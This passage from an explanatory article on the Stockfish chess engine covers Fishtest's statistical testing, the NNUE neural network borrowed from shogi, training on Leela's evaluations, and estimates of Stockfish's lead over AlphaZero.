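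About 30.3% of the games in the short test had a winner. With that share, a change worth −0.5 Elo should win 15.08% of its games and lose 15.22%, while one worth +1.5 should win 15.37% and lose 14.94%. A win is therefore slightly more probable under the better hypothesis and adds about 0.01891 to the LLR. A loss subtracts about 0.01909. A draw is equally probable under both and adds nothing. The total is

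560 × 0.01891 − 400 × 0.01909 = 10.59 − 7.64 = 2.95

which matches the number Fishtest reported.

The test passes when the LLR reaches 2.94 and fails when it reaches −2.94. These limits follow from the errors the testers are willing to accept. Debian's *SPRT.cpp*, the source code of one implementation, computes them as

upper limit = ln((1 − β) / α) = ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94
lower limit = ln(β / (1 − α)) = ln(0.05 / 0.95) ≈ −2.94

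where α is the chance of passing a change worth only the lower value, β is the chance of failing a change worth the upper value, and both are 5%. At the upper limit, the results are 19 times as probable under the better hypothesis as under the worse one.

The August 2020 change was a very large improvement by Fishtest's standards, so both of its tests ended quickly. Their estimates of 17.6 and 11.3 Elo were probably a little too high, because a successful test stops at a moment when the results look good.

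### Why one Elo point takes tens of thousands of games

A change worth one Elo point raises the expected score to 50.144%, or about 14 extra points over 10,000 games. At the draw rate of the short test, luck alone can easily move the score by 54 points in either direction, which hides the gain. The gain grows in proportion to the number of games, but the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number, so it takes about 140,000 games for the gain to equal the margin of error, at around 200 points each.

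SPRT needs fewer games on average because it stops early when the results are clear. Under the limits of the August 2020 short test, a change worth one point would take about 67,000 games on average and pass 81% of the time.

The developers have since changed the two hypotheses. The wiki's page on the *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists 0 and 2 for Stockfish's short test and 0.5 and 2.5 for the long one. These values are in "normalized Elo", which compares a gain with the random spread of the results, so that the expected length of a test doesn't depend on how many games end in draws. The chance that a change passes one test is approximately

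1 / (1 + 19^(m − g))

where g is its true gain and m is the midpoint of the two hypotheses, 1 for the short test and 1.5 for the long one. If the gain is the same at both speeds, the chances are as follows:

| True gain | Passes the short test | Passes the long test | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.2% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 50% | 19% | 9% |
| 2 | 95% | 81% | 77% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 98.8% | 98.5% |

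The two tests together pass fewer than one in a thousand useless changes, but they also reject about nine in ten changes that would have gained one Elo point.

Uri Blass, a contributor to Stockfish 4, complained about an earlier version of this trade-off in 2014. Blass thought that if a one-point gain was too small to justify adding a few lines of code, a one-point loss should be acceptable when removing them. Today's limits still treat the two differently. Fishtest tests simplifications against hypotheses of −1.75 and 0.25, and by the same formula a simplification that loses one point passes both tests only about 10% of the time. Fishtest therefore rejects most one-point gains that add code and most one-point losses that remove it. A simplification that doesn't affect the engine's strength passes both tests about 81% of the time, so useless code tends to disappear.

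### Counting games in pairs

Fishtest also plays its games in pairs and counts each pair as one result, with five possible outcomes from two losses to two wins. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes the savings in games as substantial. They come from lopsided openings, where a win and a loss would add to the random spread if counted separately but add nothing when counted as a tied pair.

In one example from the contributors' guide, the new version in a simplification's long test won 24,686 games, lost 24,547 and drew 41,999. If the two games in each pair had been independent, it should have won both in about 3,340 of the 45,616 pairs. It won both in only 41, because the side favoured by the opening won nearly every decisive game.

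For these games, counting in pairs reduces the variance, a measure of random spread, by 64%. Reaching a given precision therefore takes 64% fewer games, so the 91,232 games provided as much information as about 250,000 counted singly.

The saving depends on the openings. In January 2019, Kai Laskos reported in the forum thread *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model* (2019) that the saving was only 9% to 12% with nearly balanced openings. The August 2020 tests also saved little, 0.2% in the short test and 8% in the long one. But the 8% still mattered, because the long test's results give an LLR of only about 2.79 when counted as single games, so the test would have had to continue.

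### What the tests achieved before the neural network

Stockfish gained 120 Elo points on the CCRL rating list in the first year of Fishtest and rose to the top. In *SF Progression since Fishtest inception*, independent tester Adam Hair measured progress over the same period by playing 57 versions of Stockfish against one another, with 100 games per pair and 159,600 games in total. The version from February 2014 came out 216 Elo points above the version from February 2013.

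The gap between 120 and 216 comes mostly from the test methods. Hair matched Stockfish versions only against each other, in fast games, which produce fewer draws. CCRL matches Stockfish against many different programs. The 216 measures how thoroughly Stockfish could beat its older versions, while the 120 is a better guide to its progress against other engines.

Hair's data also suggest that Stockfish had become weaker before Fishtest. Development versions from December 2012 and January 2013 were 32 and 19 points weaker than Stockfish 2.3.1, the last release before Fishtest. The margins of error are about 11 points, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Without large tests, the developers may have merged changes that looked sensible but weakened the program.

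In Hair's test, Stockfish gained 462 points from version 2.3.1 to version 8, which was released in November 2016. Progress slowed after the first year, from about 18 points a month to fewer than 8. Hair wrote that building a strong engine had changed from a mixture of art and computer science into "an engineering process".

AlphaZero's win over version 8 in 2017 didn't change this process. Over the next two years the developers kept refining the hand-written evaluation and the alpha-beta search. When they released Stockfish 11 in January 2020, they rated it 50 points above version 10 and 150 points above version 8. They attributed the gain since version 10 to hundreds of improvements, including better evaluation of attacks on the king, better cooperation between search threads and more reliable pruning of unsound tactical lines.

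A lead of 150 points means an expected score of about 70%, while AlphaZero had scored 57.45% against version 8. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the 150 points came from games between versions of Stockfish, but the hand-written engine was clearly far from its limit when AlphaZero beat it.

### Who decides what goes in

Fishtest measures whether a change makes the engine stronger, but people decide whether to merge it. Disputes over these decisions led Costalba to resign as maintainer in June 2014. In the resignation message, which a forum member posted in *Marco steps down as Stockfish maintainer* (2014), Costalba complained of "long and annoying discussions" every time a change passed the long test, and admitted to sometimes hoping a change would fail because of the trouble it would bring. Costalba refused to accept every change that passed, though that would have been much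 less work.

Several contributors disagreed. One argued that passing the tests was so difficult that the maintainer should impose no further conditions, and that somebody could simplify complicated code later. Another poster called the disputed change a "hacky hack" that would make future work harder, and thought a maintainer needed a veto. Costalba's position has largely prevailed, since today's guide says that passing the tests does not guarantee a merge.

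Linscott quickly set up a new official copy of the code, owned by an organisation account instead of one person. One forum member feared dozens of competing versions and predicted that Stockfish would make no progress for the next few months. The competing versions did not take over, but the prediction about progress was right for a while. In Hair's test, the versions of 24 June and 21 September 2014 are one point apart, well within the margin of error. By mid-October Stockfish had gained about 20 points, and it kept improving. The pause may have had other causes, such as the summer holidays, but the project survived the loss of its maintainer.

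Others have since taken over responsibility. Joost VandeVondele published the release version of Stockfish 19, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026).

### Who pays for the games

By November 2026 Fishtest had played more than 10.3 billion games using more than 20,900 years of processor time. The average of about 64 seconds per game is plausible for a mixture of short and long tests. These figures come from the project's list of its largest donors of processor time, which the developers have had to correct before. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230528-1803* (2023), VandeVondele recalculated the list from Fishtest's database in May 2023 because the previous version had given inaccurate numbers of games.

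Volunteers get little except recognition. Fishtest shows how many games each volunteer's machines have played, and an early participant in *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing* hoped this scoreboard would create healthy competition. The Stockfish code also includes a list of top donors, which the developer Stéphane Nicolet updated in November 2018 with everyone who had given more than 10,000 hours (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20181108-1609*, 2018).

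Most volunteers lend between one and 32 cores. In 2019, Bojun Guo connected a whole data centre, and Fishtest at times had 17,466 cores playing 25,600 games per minute. At that speed, Fishtest would have taken little more than a day to play as many games as AlphaZero did in training, and less than three minutes to run a 67,000-game test. By the release of Stockfish 16 in 2023, the developers said that Fishtest could run tests on tens of thousands of cores.

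Volunteers don't contribute equally to Stockfish's testing. A few large donors of computing time can greatly speed it up, and it would slow down if they left. Donating doesn't give them control over the engine, because every change still has to pass the same tests and review.

### Gains against itself

Stockfish's developers test almost every change by playing the new version against the old one, which takes much less computing than testing each version against a different engine. Suppose they can run 40,000 games. If the two versions play each other, the result measures the difference directly. If each version instead plays 20,000 games against Leela, each result has a margin of error about 1.4 times as large, and subtracting one result from the other multiplies it by 1.4 again. The margin doubles, so they would need four times as many games to get the same precision.

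Outside testers run into this problem all the time. In January 2025 one forum member worried that Stockfish had become weaker for the third time in a row in the tests of Stefan Pohl, who matches it against other engines. Pohl (2025), in *SPCC*, replied that the drop was two points and the margin of error four. When comparing two such results, the margin rises to

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7

This is far too coarse for judging changes worth one or two points. In the thread *Self testing vs Gauntlets* (2024), another participant went too far in arguing that anything other than self-testing breaks the logic of SPRT. A similar statistical test could compare two versions through a common opponent, but it would be slow.

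The drawback of self-testing is that both versions usually have the same blind spots. If both misjudge a certain kind of fortress, neither can punish the other's error, and a change that fixes the problem may win no extra games. Stockfish 8 lost games to AlphaZero in which it evaluated its position as fine for 20 moves, and playing against its previous version might never have exposed that weakness. Lai of the AlphaZero team noted that changes can also pass by exploiting the old version's mistakes.

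Fishtest's regression tests don't solve this, because Stockfish is still playing against itself. The developers play 40,000 long games between the current version and an earlier release to check that the gains from many small changes add up, which protects against an accumulation of false passes. Tournaments such as TCEC provide an outside check, but with far fewer games.

The other weakness is that Fishtest favours small steps. In the forum thread *sprt and margin of error*, Linscott said that Fishtest's settings were optimised for measuring small improvements, and that someone who expected a gain of 60 or 70 points would choose different ones. Ideas that only work in combination with several others are a harder problem, because each may fail when a contributor tests it alone. The rules let contributors test two narrowly failed changes together, but only if both are trivial.

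Small changes, such as one that made Stockfish 0.41% faster on 32 threads, still add up to a noticeable improvement. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 points over version 18. Some followers of the project think there is little left to find. In February 2026, Jouni Uski wrote in a thread about one of Pohl's *SPCC* tests that most changes were now tiny speed-ups and there seemed to be no need to download Stockfish again before 2027. The idea for the neural network, Stockfish's biggest advance, came from programmers of shogi engines rather than from small changes to Stockfish's own code.

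## How did Stockfish come to use a neural network?

Stockfish's neural network came from computer shogi. Yu Nasu, a Japanese programmer, published the design in April 2018. Hisayori Noda, from the same shogi team, adapted it for Stockfish, and the developers merged it into the official program in August 2020. In their tests the engine became about 90 Elo points stronger, although it searched only half as many positions per second. Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search and still ran on an ordinary processor. Since 2021 the developers have also trained the network on billions of positions evaluated by Leela, which learned chess by AlphaZero's method.

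### A design for shogi

In Chessdom's December 2018 interview with Komodo's developers, *Komodo MCTS Monte Carlo Tree Search is the new star of TCEC*, Larry Kaufman predicted that the strongest engine would probably combine a neural network with alpha-beta search. His prediction followed from his complaint that ignoring power use removes the penalty for using a graphics chip, in which case a conventional engine should use one too. He was right about the combination, but the network that made it work did not need a graphics chip. Nasu had published it eight months earlier, in Japanese, for a shogi tournament.

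Most top shogi programs of the time evaluated a position by adding up weights, as Stockfish did, but they used machine learning to set a weight for each arrangement of three pieces. Nasu (2018) explained in *EUNN* that this worked so well because, after a move, the program only had to correct the total for the arrangements that involved the moved piece, so it could use a huge number of weights and still be fast. But an arrangement always counted the same, even if it was strong in one position and useless in another.

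A neural network can make that distinction. But networks of AlphaZero's type were slow, and shogi programmers ran them on graphics chips, which save time by evaluating positions in batches. Batches don't suit alpha-beta search, which uses each result to decide which lines to skip. Nasu wrote that by March 2018 no shogi program with such a network had reached the top level, except AlphaZero, which ran on special hardware.

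Nasu designed a network that an ordinary processor could evaluate one position at a time, updating the calculation after each move as it did with the sum of weights. Nasu chose the network's size so that the engine would search as many positions per second as before. The paper contains no experiments. Nasu referred readers to the results of the upcoming World Computer Shogi Championship, where the program would play for the first time, for its strength.

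The open-source shogi engine YaneuraOu, by Motohiro Isozaki, won the next year's championship with Nasu's type of evaluation. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *YaneuraOu*, the engine uses an adaptation of Stockfish's search, and 16 other programs in that championship listed YaneuraOu among their components, so shogi programmers had already borrowed a great deal from Stockfish. The wiki's page *Stockfish NNUE* reports that Noda built Nasu's network into Stockfish 10 in 2019 as a proof of concept, and wanted to give something back to the Stockfish community. It cites a June 2019 post in which Isozaki predicted, fairly accurately, that the network could make Stockfish about 100 points stronger.

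### Yes-or-no inputs

The network Stockfish adopted has two lists of inputs, one for each king. Every input is the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as "Is my king on g8 and an enemy knight on f5?" There is one input for every combination of a square for the king (64), a type of other piece (10, counting own and enemy pieces separately) and a square for that piece (64):

64 × 10 × 64 = 40,960

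The program actually had 41,024 inputs per list, including 64 unused ones left over from shogi, where players can put captured pieces back on the board.

Every input includes the king's square, so the value of a piece can depend on where the king stands. For example, a white knight on f5 is usually more dangerous to a black king on g8 than to one on c8. These two combinations of king and knight squares are separate inputs with separate weights, so training can give them different values.

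Each piece other than the kings switches on exactly one input in each list, so at most 30 of a list's 41,024 inputs are on.

Each input has a column of 256 weights. For each list, the program adds up the columns of the inputs that are on, plus a fixed column b of starting values:

v = b + the sum of W_j over all inputs j that are on

Here W_j is the column for input j. The result v is a list of 256 numbers for each king, or 512 in total. The program puts the numbers for the side to move first, so their order encodes whose turn it is. Both lists use the same weights because a black king near a white knight is in the same kind of danger as a white king near a black knight.

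So far the network has only computed 512 sums. The program then replaces every negative sum with 0 and every sum above 1 with 1. Suppose one of the sums starts at −0.5, gains 0.5 if an enemy queen is near the king and gains another 0.5 if an enemy knight is near it. With neither piece nearby, the sum is −0.5, which the program replaces with 0. With one it is 0, and with both it is 0.5. The result is 0 unless both pieces are near the king, and no simple sum of separate values for the queen and the knight can behave this way.

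Three small layers then turn the 512 numbers into 32, those into another 32, and those into a single evaluation. The network's first layer has about 10.5 million weights, and these three have 17,440 in total.

The inputs leave out some information relevant to the rules, such as castling rights and how close the game is to a draw by the fifty-move rule. Stockfish accounts for the fifty-move rule after the network has run, by moving the evaluation towards zero as the draw approaches. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) points out that such gaps matter little, because the engine uses the network only for a quick estimate at the end of each line and leaves the rest to a very deep search.

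### What one knight move costs

The program does not add up the columns again for every position. It keeps the 512 sums in memory and corrects them after each move:

new v = old v − the columns of inputs that went off + the columns of inputs that came on

Suppose a game begins 1.e4 e5 and White now plays the knight from g1 to f3. In the list for White's king, the input "king on e1, own knight on g1" goes off and "king on e1, own knight on f3" comes on. In the list for Black's king, "king on e8, enemy knight on g1" goes off and "king on e8, enemy knight on f3" comes on. The program subtracts one column and adds one column in each list, and each column has 256 numbers:

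2 lists × 2 columns × 256 = 1,024 additions and subtractions

Rebuilding the sums from the 30 pieces on the board would take 2 × 30 × 256 = 15,360 additions. A program that ignored all the zeros and multiplied every input by every weight would need 2 × 41,024 × 256, or about 21 million multiplications. The small layers cost the same in each case, 512 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 = 17,440 multiplications:

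| Method | First layer | Small layers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the stored sums | 1,024 | 17,440 | 18,464 |
| Add up the columns for all 30 pieces | 15,360 | 17,440 | 32,800 |
| Multiply every input by every weight | 21,004,288 | 17,440 | 21,021,728 |

(The table leaves out the additions that go with the multiplications.)

Correcting the sums takes a fifteenth of the computation needed to add up the pieces again, but the small layers then account for most of the remaining computation. Most of their inputs change with every move, so Nasu kept these layers small. They use 8-bit whole numbers and the first layer uses 16-bit ones, because processors can handle many such numbers with one instruction. With AVX2, a set of instructions common in home computers, one instruction adds 16 pairs of 16-bit numbers or multiplies 32 pairs of 8-bit numbers. The 1,024 additions take 64 instructions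 and the 17,440 multiplications take about 545.

A capture also switches off the captured piece's input, so the program has to add or subtract three columns per list instead of two. A king move takes more work. Every input in that king's list includes the king's square, so they all change at once and the program has to add up the list again. Later versions of Stockfish reduce this work by storing the last sums they calculated for each king position and updating those.

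AlphaZero's network needs about 1.77 billion operations per position, some 96,000 times as many as the 18,464 in the table. The engines' speeds differ much less, because graphics chips and TPUs do far more arithmetic per second than an ordinary processor. According to cp4space, Stockfish searches about 100 million positions per second with the hand-written evaluation and 50 million with the network, which is 1,250 times Leela's 40,000. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, also gives 50 million, but says this is 500 times Leela's speed, which would put Leela at 100,000. Both ratios come from particular machines, but by either one, Stockfish with a neural network still searches hundreds of times more positions than Leela.

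Stockfish's neural network, NNUE, is so small that sending a position to a graphics card and waiting for the answer would take longer than evaluating it on the processor. Anyone with an ordinary computer could therefore use the new Stockfish at full strength. In *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), Dominik Klein compared AlphaZero to Benz's first motor car and NNUE to the Ford Model T.

### The merge in 2020

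Noda's version got little attention among chess programmers until May 2020, when Henk Drost announced it on a computer chess forum. Volunteers then trained one network after another, and by July some of these networks were beating the official Stockfish. The volunteers needed far less computing power than Leela's did. One or a few people could train a good network within days, using a single program that Noda had written.

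At first it was unclear how much stronger the new evaluation was. Chess.com ran a 600-game tournament between Stockfish with the network, Stockfish 11 and Leela. Leela won three more games than it lost, Stockfish with the network won as many as it lost, and Stockfish 11 lost three more than it won. If each engine played 400 games, those margins correspond to less than 3 Elo points, and Copeland described the three as nearly indistinguishable.

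The developers' own tests were much larger and gave a clear answer. In the announcement of the merge on 6 August, Stockfish's developers reported two matches on Fishtest between the network and the hand-written evaluation. Both sides used the same search:

| Conditions | Games | Network won–drew–lost | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds plus 0.1 per move, one thread | 60,000 | 24,193–27,264–8,543 | 92.8 ± 2.1 |
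| 20 seconds plus 0.2 per move, eight threads | 40,000 | 12,756–24,567–2,677 | 89.5 ± 2.0 |

The Chess.com result contradicts this less than it seems to. The networks were improving from week to week, and the developers noted that the gain depended on the hardware. The gain was also measured in self-tests, and Stockfish's gains against itself usually shrink against other engines. Even so, 90 points was an unusually large gain for one change. Stockfish had gained about 150 points in the three years between versions 8 and 11, so this was nearly two years of normal progress.

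Version 12 followed on 2 September. In *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, Doggers took the 130-point figure from the developers' tests against version 11 and wrote that Chess.com's computer matches had recently confirmed it. The gain also includes other improvements made since January and changes that adapted the rest of the engine to the network. Stockfish's developers said version 12 typically won at least ten times as many game pairs against version 11 as it lost.

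### The end of the hand-written evaluation

For almost three years after the merge, Stockfish had two evaluations, the neural network and a hand-written one. Within days of the merge, the developers limited the network to positions where the two sides had roughly equal material. The hand-written evaluation was faster, and a rough evaluation is good enough when one side is a rook ahead.

Stockfish then relied less on its classical evaluation. By 2023 it used this evaluation only for positions that were nearly decided, but the evaluation still made up about a quarter of the code. The developers had stopped improving it and kept it partly because they thought it might lead to new inputs for the network or ideas for the search. It never did, according to Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, the note that accompanied its removal in July 2023.

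Deleting the hand-written evaluation made Stockfish slightly weaker. The new version lost 2.4, 1.7 and 1.7 Elo points in three matches of 100,000 games each. A change that lost this much would almost certainly have failed Fishtest's usual standard for simplifications. The maintainers accepted it because they no longer wanted to keep up so much code for so small a benefit, and they hoped a fast, less accurate network could replace the hand-written evaluation.

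Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first version without any hand-written evaluation. It included a small second network for positions that were easily decided. Stockfish's developers removed this network in version 19 because it evaluated some positions badly, and the engine played those positions better without it.

The old evaluation was still good when the developers deleted it. One participant in the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* tested a copy of Stockfish 16 that used only the old evaluation. In fast games it was about 30 to 40 rating points stronger than the last version before the network, and it ranked around 14th or 15th among all engines. The old evaluation had barely changed in the three years between the two versions, so the gain must have come mostly from the search.

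### Learning from Leela

The network learns by supervised training on target values that Noda's tools got from Stockfish itself. Stockfish searched each position to a moderate depth using its hand-written evaluation, and the network learned to predict the result without searching. Stockfish could then use the network in place of the hand-written evaluation, search more positions and produce better targets for the next network. A reader of cp4space commented that the Stockfish project was already training its networks this way. The process is a simpler form of the loop that trained AlphaZero.

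For Stockfish, as for Leela, producing the targets takes far more computation than training on them, and Leela's volunteers had already made a huge collection of evaluated positions. When Stockfish's developers released version 13 in early 2021, they announced that the two projects would work together.

Stockfish 14, released in July 2021, was the first result of a collaboration with the Leela team. The Leela team supplied billions of positions evaluated by Leela, and Stockfish's developers combined them with billions of their own. The developers said that being able to use both collections freely was essential.

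The proportion of training data from Leela then grew. In 2024 Stockfish's developers described Leela's data as "essential for training our NNUE networks". For version 18, in January 2026, they used more than 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations. For version 19, in September 2026, they used hundreds of billions and had a strong Leela network re-evaluate all of them.

This rescoring matters because the original values came from many different players. An old, weak Leela network might have given White a clear advantage in a position that a current network scores as a draw. If the training data contains both values for similar positions, the small network learns something in between. After rescoring, every target comes from the same source.

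Producing this data took a lot of computing. Suppose Leela searched 600 positions for each stored evaluation, as it did for one of its published collections. At cp4space's speed of 40,000 positions per second, a single machine would need about 48 years to produce 100 billion such evaluations. This estimate is rough because Leela's networks differ greatly in speed. Stockfish's volunteers did not have to supply that computing.

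It is less clear why Leela's evaluations make better training data than Stockfish's own. Leela's networks are much larger, so they can judge a position more accurately without a deep search. Leela also makes different mistakes, and a network that learns only from Stockfish's search will probably inherit Stockfish's blind spots. But the developers changed the data, the design and the training program together in version 14, so its results can't show how much the data contributed. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) complains that programmers give only vague advice on building good training data and don't explain why it works.

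### Sixteen designs in six years

The current network has little in common with Nasu's except the principle of correcting stored sums. The main changes up to version 19 were:

| Version | Released | Design of the network | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | September 2020 | 41,024 inputs and 256 sums for each king | Millions of positions with Stockfish's evaluations |
| 13 | February 2021 | The same, with faster code | Billions of positions |
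| 14 | July 2021 | 45,056 inputs and 520 sums for each king | Billions of positions each from Leela and Stockfish |
| 15 and 15.1 | April and December 2022 | Fourth and fifth designs | Version 15.1 adds games with shuffled starting positions |
| 16 | June 2023 | Sixth design, 1,536 sums for each king | More of Leela's data |
| 16.1 | February 2024 | Eighth design, with a small second network | Leela's data |
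| 18 | January 2026 | Tenth design, with threat inputs | Over 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations |
| 19 | September 2026 | Sixteenth design, with pawn-pair inputs and no second network | Hundreds of billions, all rescored by a Leela network |

Tomasz Sobczyk and Gary Linscott, who had started both Fishtest and Leela, helped start the program that trained the network for version 14. The program ran on a graphics card and could train a good network in a couple of hours. Version 14 also began to treat different phases of the game differently, which Isozaki had recommended in August 2020 because it had worked in shogi.

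The developers mostly made the first layer wider. A wider layer has more sums to correct, but each move still affects only a few inputs. According to posts in the forum threads *Stockfish 16 released* and *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, the number of sums went from 1,024 to 1,536 shortly before version 16 and to 3,072 soon after it. That is 12 times as many as in version 12, so the knight move from g1 to f3 would take 12,288 additions instead of the 1,024 needed in version 12.

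Processing all these sums would also make the small layers much slower. But the program replaces negative sums with zeros, which leaves many zeros. Multiplying a zero by a weight adds nothing, so Stockfish's developers made the program skip those multiplications.

A change from August 2026 shows how closely the developers have to balance accuracy against speed. They trained a network with a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, mainly to save time and memory. The new network turned out to be more accurate, but only about half of its values were zero, compared with more than 60% before, so it ran more slowly. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) lists the tests, from which the Elo figures follow:

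| Test | Games | Won–drew–lost | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short games | 376,800 | 97,403–181,315–98,082 | −0.6 |
| Short games, with the clock counting positions instead of seconds | 22,812 | 6,130–10,791–5,891 | 3.6 |
| Very long games | 139,242 | 36,650–66,344–36,248 | 1.0 |
| Longest games | 71,720 | 18,989–34,090–18,641 | 1.7 |

When both versions could search the same number of positions, the new network was clearly better. With a normal clock, its slowness made it weaker in short games, but its accuracy more than made up for this in longer ones. The developers adopted the network because they care most about long games.

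The developers have also given the network new kinds of input. The original inputs describe where each piece stands in relation to a king, but not which pieces attack each other. The small layers had to work this out from the sums, with little capacity to do so. The threat inputs in version 18 represent attacks directly. One move can therefore change many more inputs, because the moving piece may start or stop attacking several others and open lines for the pieces behind it. For version 19 they removed the threat inputs they found redundant and added others for pairs of pawns, which presumably help the network judge the pawn structure.

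### Did Stockfish beat AlphaZero's approach?

When AlphaZero beat Stockfish in 2017, AlphaZero's evaluation was learned and Stockfish's was hand-written. Stockfish has since adopted the learned approach completely. With a neural network instead of its hand-written evaluation, it was about 90 rating points stronger, even though it searched half as fast, and three years later the developers deleted the old evaluation. Stockfish's later success is therefore not evidence that hand-written rules can compete with machine learning.

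Stockfish's developers kept alpha-beta search instead of switching to Monte Carlo tree search, and their engine has led computer chess since 2020. Silver and colleagues had expected alpha-beta search to pick out a neural network's errors. These errors are a problem for Stockfish, but its developers have found ways to reduce them. Version 18 includes a technique called correction history. If the search keeps finding that the network is too optimistic about a certain kind of position, the engine lowers its evaluations of similar positions for the rest of the search. According to the developers, this and other refinements also made Stockfish much better at evaluating fortresses, the positions that had defeated AlphaZero.

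Speed probably mattered at least as much. AlphaZero's network was too slow for a search that examines tens of millions of positions per second, and before Nasu nobody had found a network fast enough and good enough for such a search. Nasu knew AlphaZero's design but chose a very different one that drew more on the old shogi evaluations.

The training data makes it harder to credit Stockfish's strength to its own approach alone. Leela learned chess as AlphaZero did, by playing against itself, and Stockfish's network is now trained to match Leela's evaluations. In that sense Stockfish learns by AlphaZero's method, though it still plays by its own. Stockfish had already become much stronger without Leela's data in 2020, when a network trained on Stockfish's own evaluations added about 90 points in the developers' tests. But every major version since 14 has used Leela's data, and the release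 notes don't include the strength of a current network trained without it.

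## How much stronger are today's engines than AlphaZero was?

The AlphaZero of the 2017 and 2018 matches never played a Stockfish newer than the development version of January 2018, so any figure for the gap between it and today's engines is an estimate from other matches. The most reasonable estimate is that Stockfish 19 is about 200 to 250 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero on comparable hardware, but this could easily be wrong by 100 points. It is much more certain that Stockfish is now stronger.

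### Adding up Stockfish's gains

The simplest way to estimate the gap is to start from Stockfish 8, which AlphaZero beat by 52 Elo points in their 1,000-game match, and add the gain Stockfish's developers reported for each later version. They measured version 18 against version 17, so its figure already includes the gain from the minor release 17.1.

| Version | Measured against | Stated gain (Elo) | Running total | Game pairs won for each one lost |
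|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 8 | 150 | 150 | – |
| 12 | 11 | about 130 | 280 | at least 10 |
| 13 | 12 | at least 35 | 315 | – |
| 16 | 15 | up to 50 | 365 | up to 12 |
| 17 | 16 | up to 46 | 411 | up to 4.5 |
| 18 | 17 | up to 46 | 457 | 4 |
| 19 | 18 | up to 44 | 501 | more than 3 |

The sum leaves out versions 14 and 15, which presumably gained something too. Subtracting AlphaZero's lead of 52 points from 501 leaves Stockfish 19 ahead by 449 points, or by about 400 if AlphaZero's lead was 100 points, the 2017 figure. A lead of 449 points means an expected score of 93%.

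That is almost certainly too high, because the developers got these figures by playing Stockfish against its own older versions. For version 16, they state that the 50-point gain came from "self-play". Versions 16 to 19 have nearly the same Elo gain, but the ratio of game pairs won to lost, shown in the last column, fell from 12 to about 3. The ratio evidently depends on the test conditions as well as on the improvement, so it can't measure progress across releases.

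### How much do self-tests exaggerate?

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a forum post from the time of Stockfish 14, compares two measures of Stockfish's progress over eight years. Between versions 3 and 13, Stockfish gained 631 points in the developers' self-tests but only 379, or 60% as much, on the CCRL list, where it plays many different engines. The ratio was similar in the first year of Fishtest, when Stockfish gained 216 points in Adam Hair's self-tests and 120 on the CCRL list.

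The stated gains don't add up even when Stockfish is tested only against itself. The gains announced for the four releases from Stockfish 16 to Stockfish 19 total 186 points. But when Next Chess Move matched a development version from 1 September 2026, four days before the release of Stockfish 19, against Stockfish 15, it measured a lead of only 131. Part of the difference is probably due to the announcements giving gains of "up to" a certain number, since the developers test at several speeds and seem to quote the best result. Next Chess Move may also have used different openings and thinking times.

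The clearest example of a self-test gain shrinking against another engine comes from TCEC. Stockfish added a neural network in August 2020, between two superfinals against Leela, and gained about 90 Elo points in self-tests. It had won the earlier superfinal, with its hand-written evaluation, by 53.5 to 46.5. Another 90 Elo points should have raised that to about 66 to 34, but Stockfish won the next superfinal by only 54.5 to 45.5. Leela had also improved a little in those months, and each match had only 100 games, but a 90-point gain should still have been visible.

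If 60% of the stated gains count against other engines, the calculation becomes

0.60 × 501 ≈ 301
301 − 52 ≈ 249

With AlphaZero's 2017 lead of 100 points, the result is about 200. But the 60% comes from a rating list with many conventional engines, and AlphaZero was a very different opponent. DeepMind tested only one newer Stockfish against it, the January 2018 version. Matthew Lai described the result as very similar to the one against Stockfish 8, so a year of Stockfish's progress had made little difference.

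A lead of 250 Elo points corresponds to an expected score of 81%, but Stockfish 19 would probably score well below that against AlphaZero from the normal starting position, however much better it is. To score 81% without losing a game, an engine would have to win 62% of its games and draw the rest. AlphaZero and Stockfish 8 drew 84% of their games from that position, and better play generally means more draws.

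### Leela as a bridge

Leela allows another estimate, because it has played Stockfish since 2018. In February 2019, a Leela network of AlphaZero's size and design lost the season 14 superfinal to Stockfish by one point. If that Leela was about as strong as AlphaZero, so was the Stockfish it played, which was slightly newer than version 10. The stated gains since version 10 total 401 Elo points, and 60% of that is about 240.

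This nearly matches the 249 from the first method, but the two calculations share all their figures from version 11 onwards, so their agreement supports only the starting point. Stockfish gained about 100 points in self-tests between versions 8 and 10. Scaled to 60%, that is about 60 points, close to AlphaZero's lead of 52. Leela's match and DeepMind's own therefore both put AlphaZero roughly level with the Stockfish of late 2018.

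Stockfish has won every superfinal since season 18. The results come from the list of champions kept by Chessdom, and the leads follow from the Elo formula:

| Season | Ended | Opponent | Stockfish won–drew–lost | Stockfish's score | Lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | July 2020 | Leela | 23–61–16 | 53.5 | 24 |
| 19 | October 2020 | Leela | 18–73–9 | 54.5 | 31 |
| 20 | February 2021 | Leela | 14–78–8 | 53 | 21 |
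| 21 | August 2021 | Leela | 19–74–7 | 56 | 42 |
| 22 | April 2022 | KomodoDragon | 28–63–9 | 59.5 | 67 |
| 23 | November 2022 | Leela | 27–63–10 | 58.5 | 60 |
| 24 | April 2023 | Leela | 20–64–16 | 52 | 14 |
| 25 | October 2023 | Leela | 27–50–23 | 52 | 14 |
| 26 | June 2024 | Leela | 31–52–17 | 57 | 49 |
| 27 | January 2025 | Leela | 35–47–18 | 58.5 | 60 |
| 28 | September 2025 | Leela | 36–43–21 | 57.5 | 53 |
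| 29 | April 2026 | Reckless | 41–36–23 | 59 | 63 |

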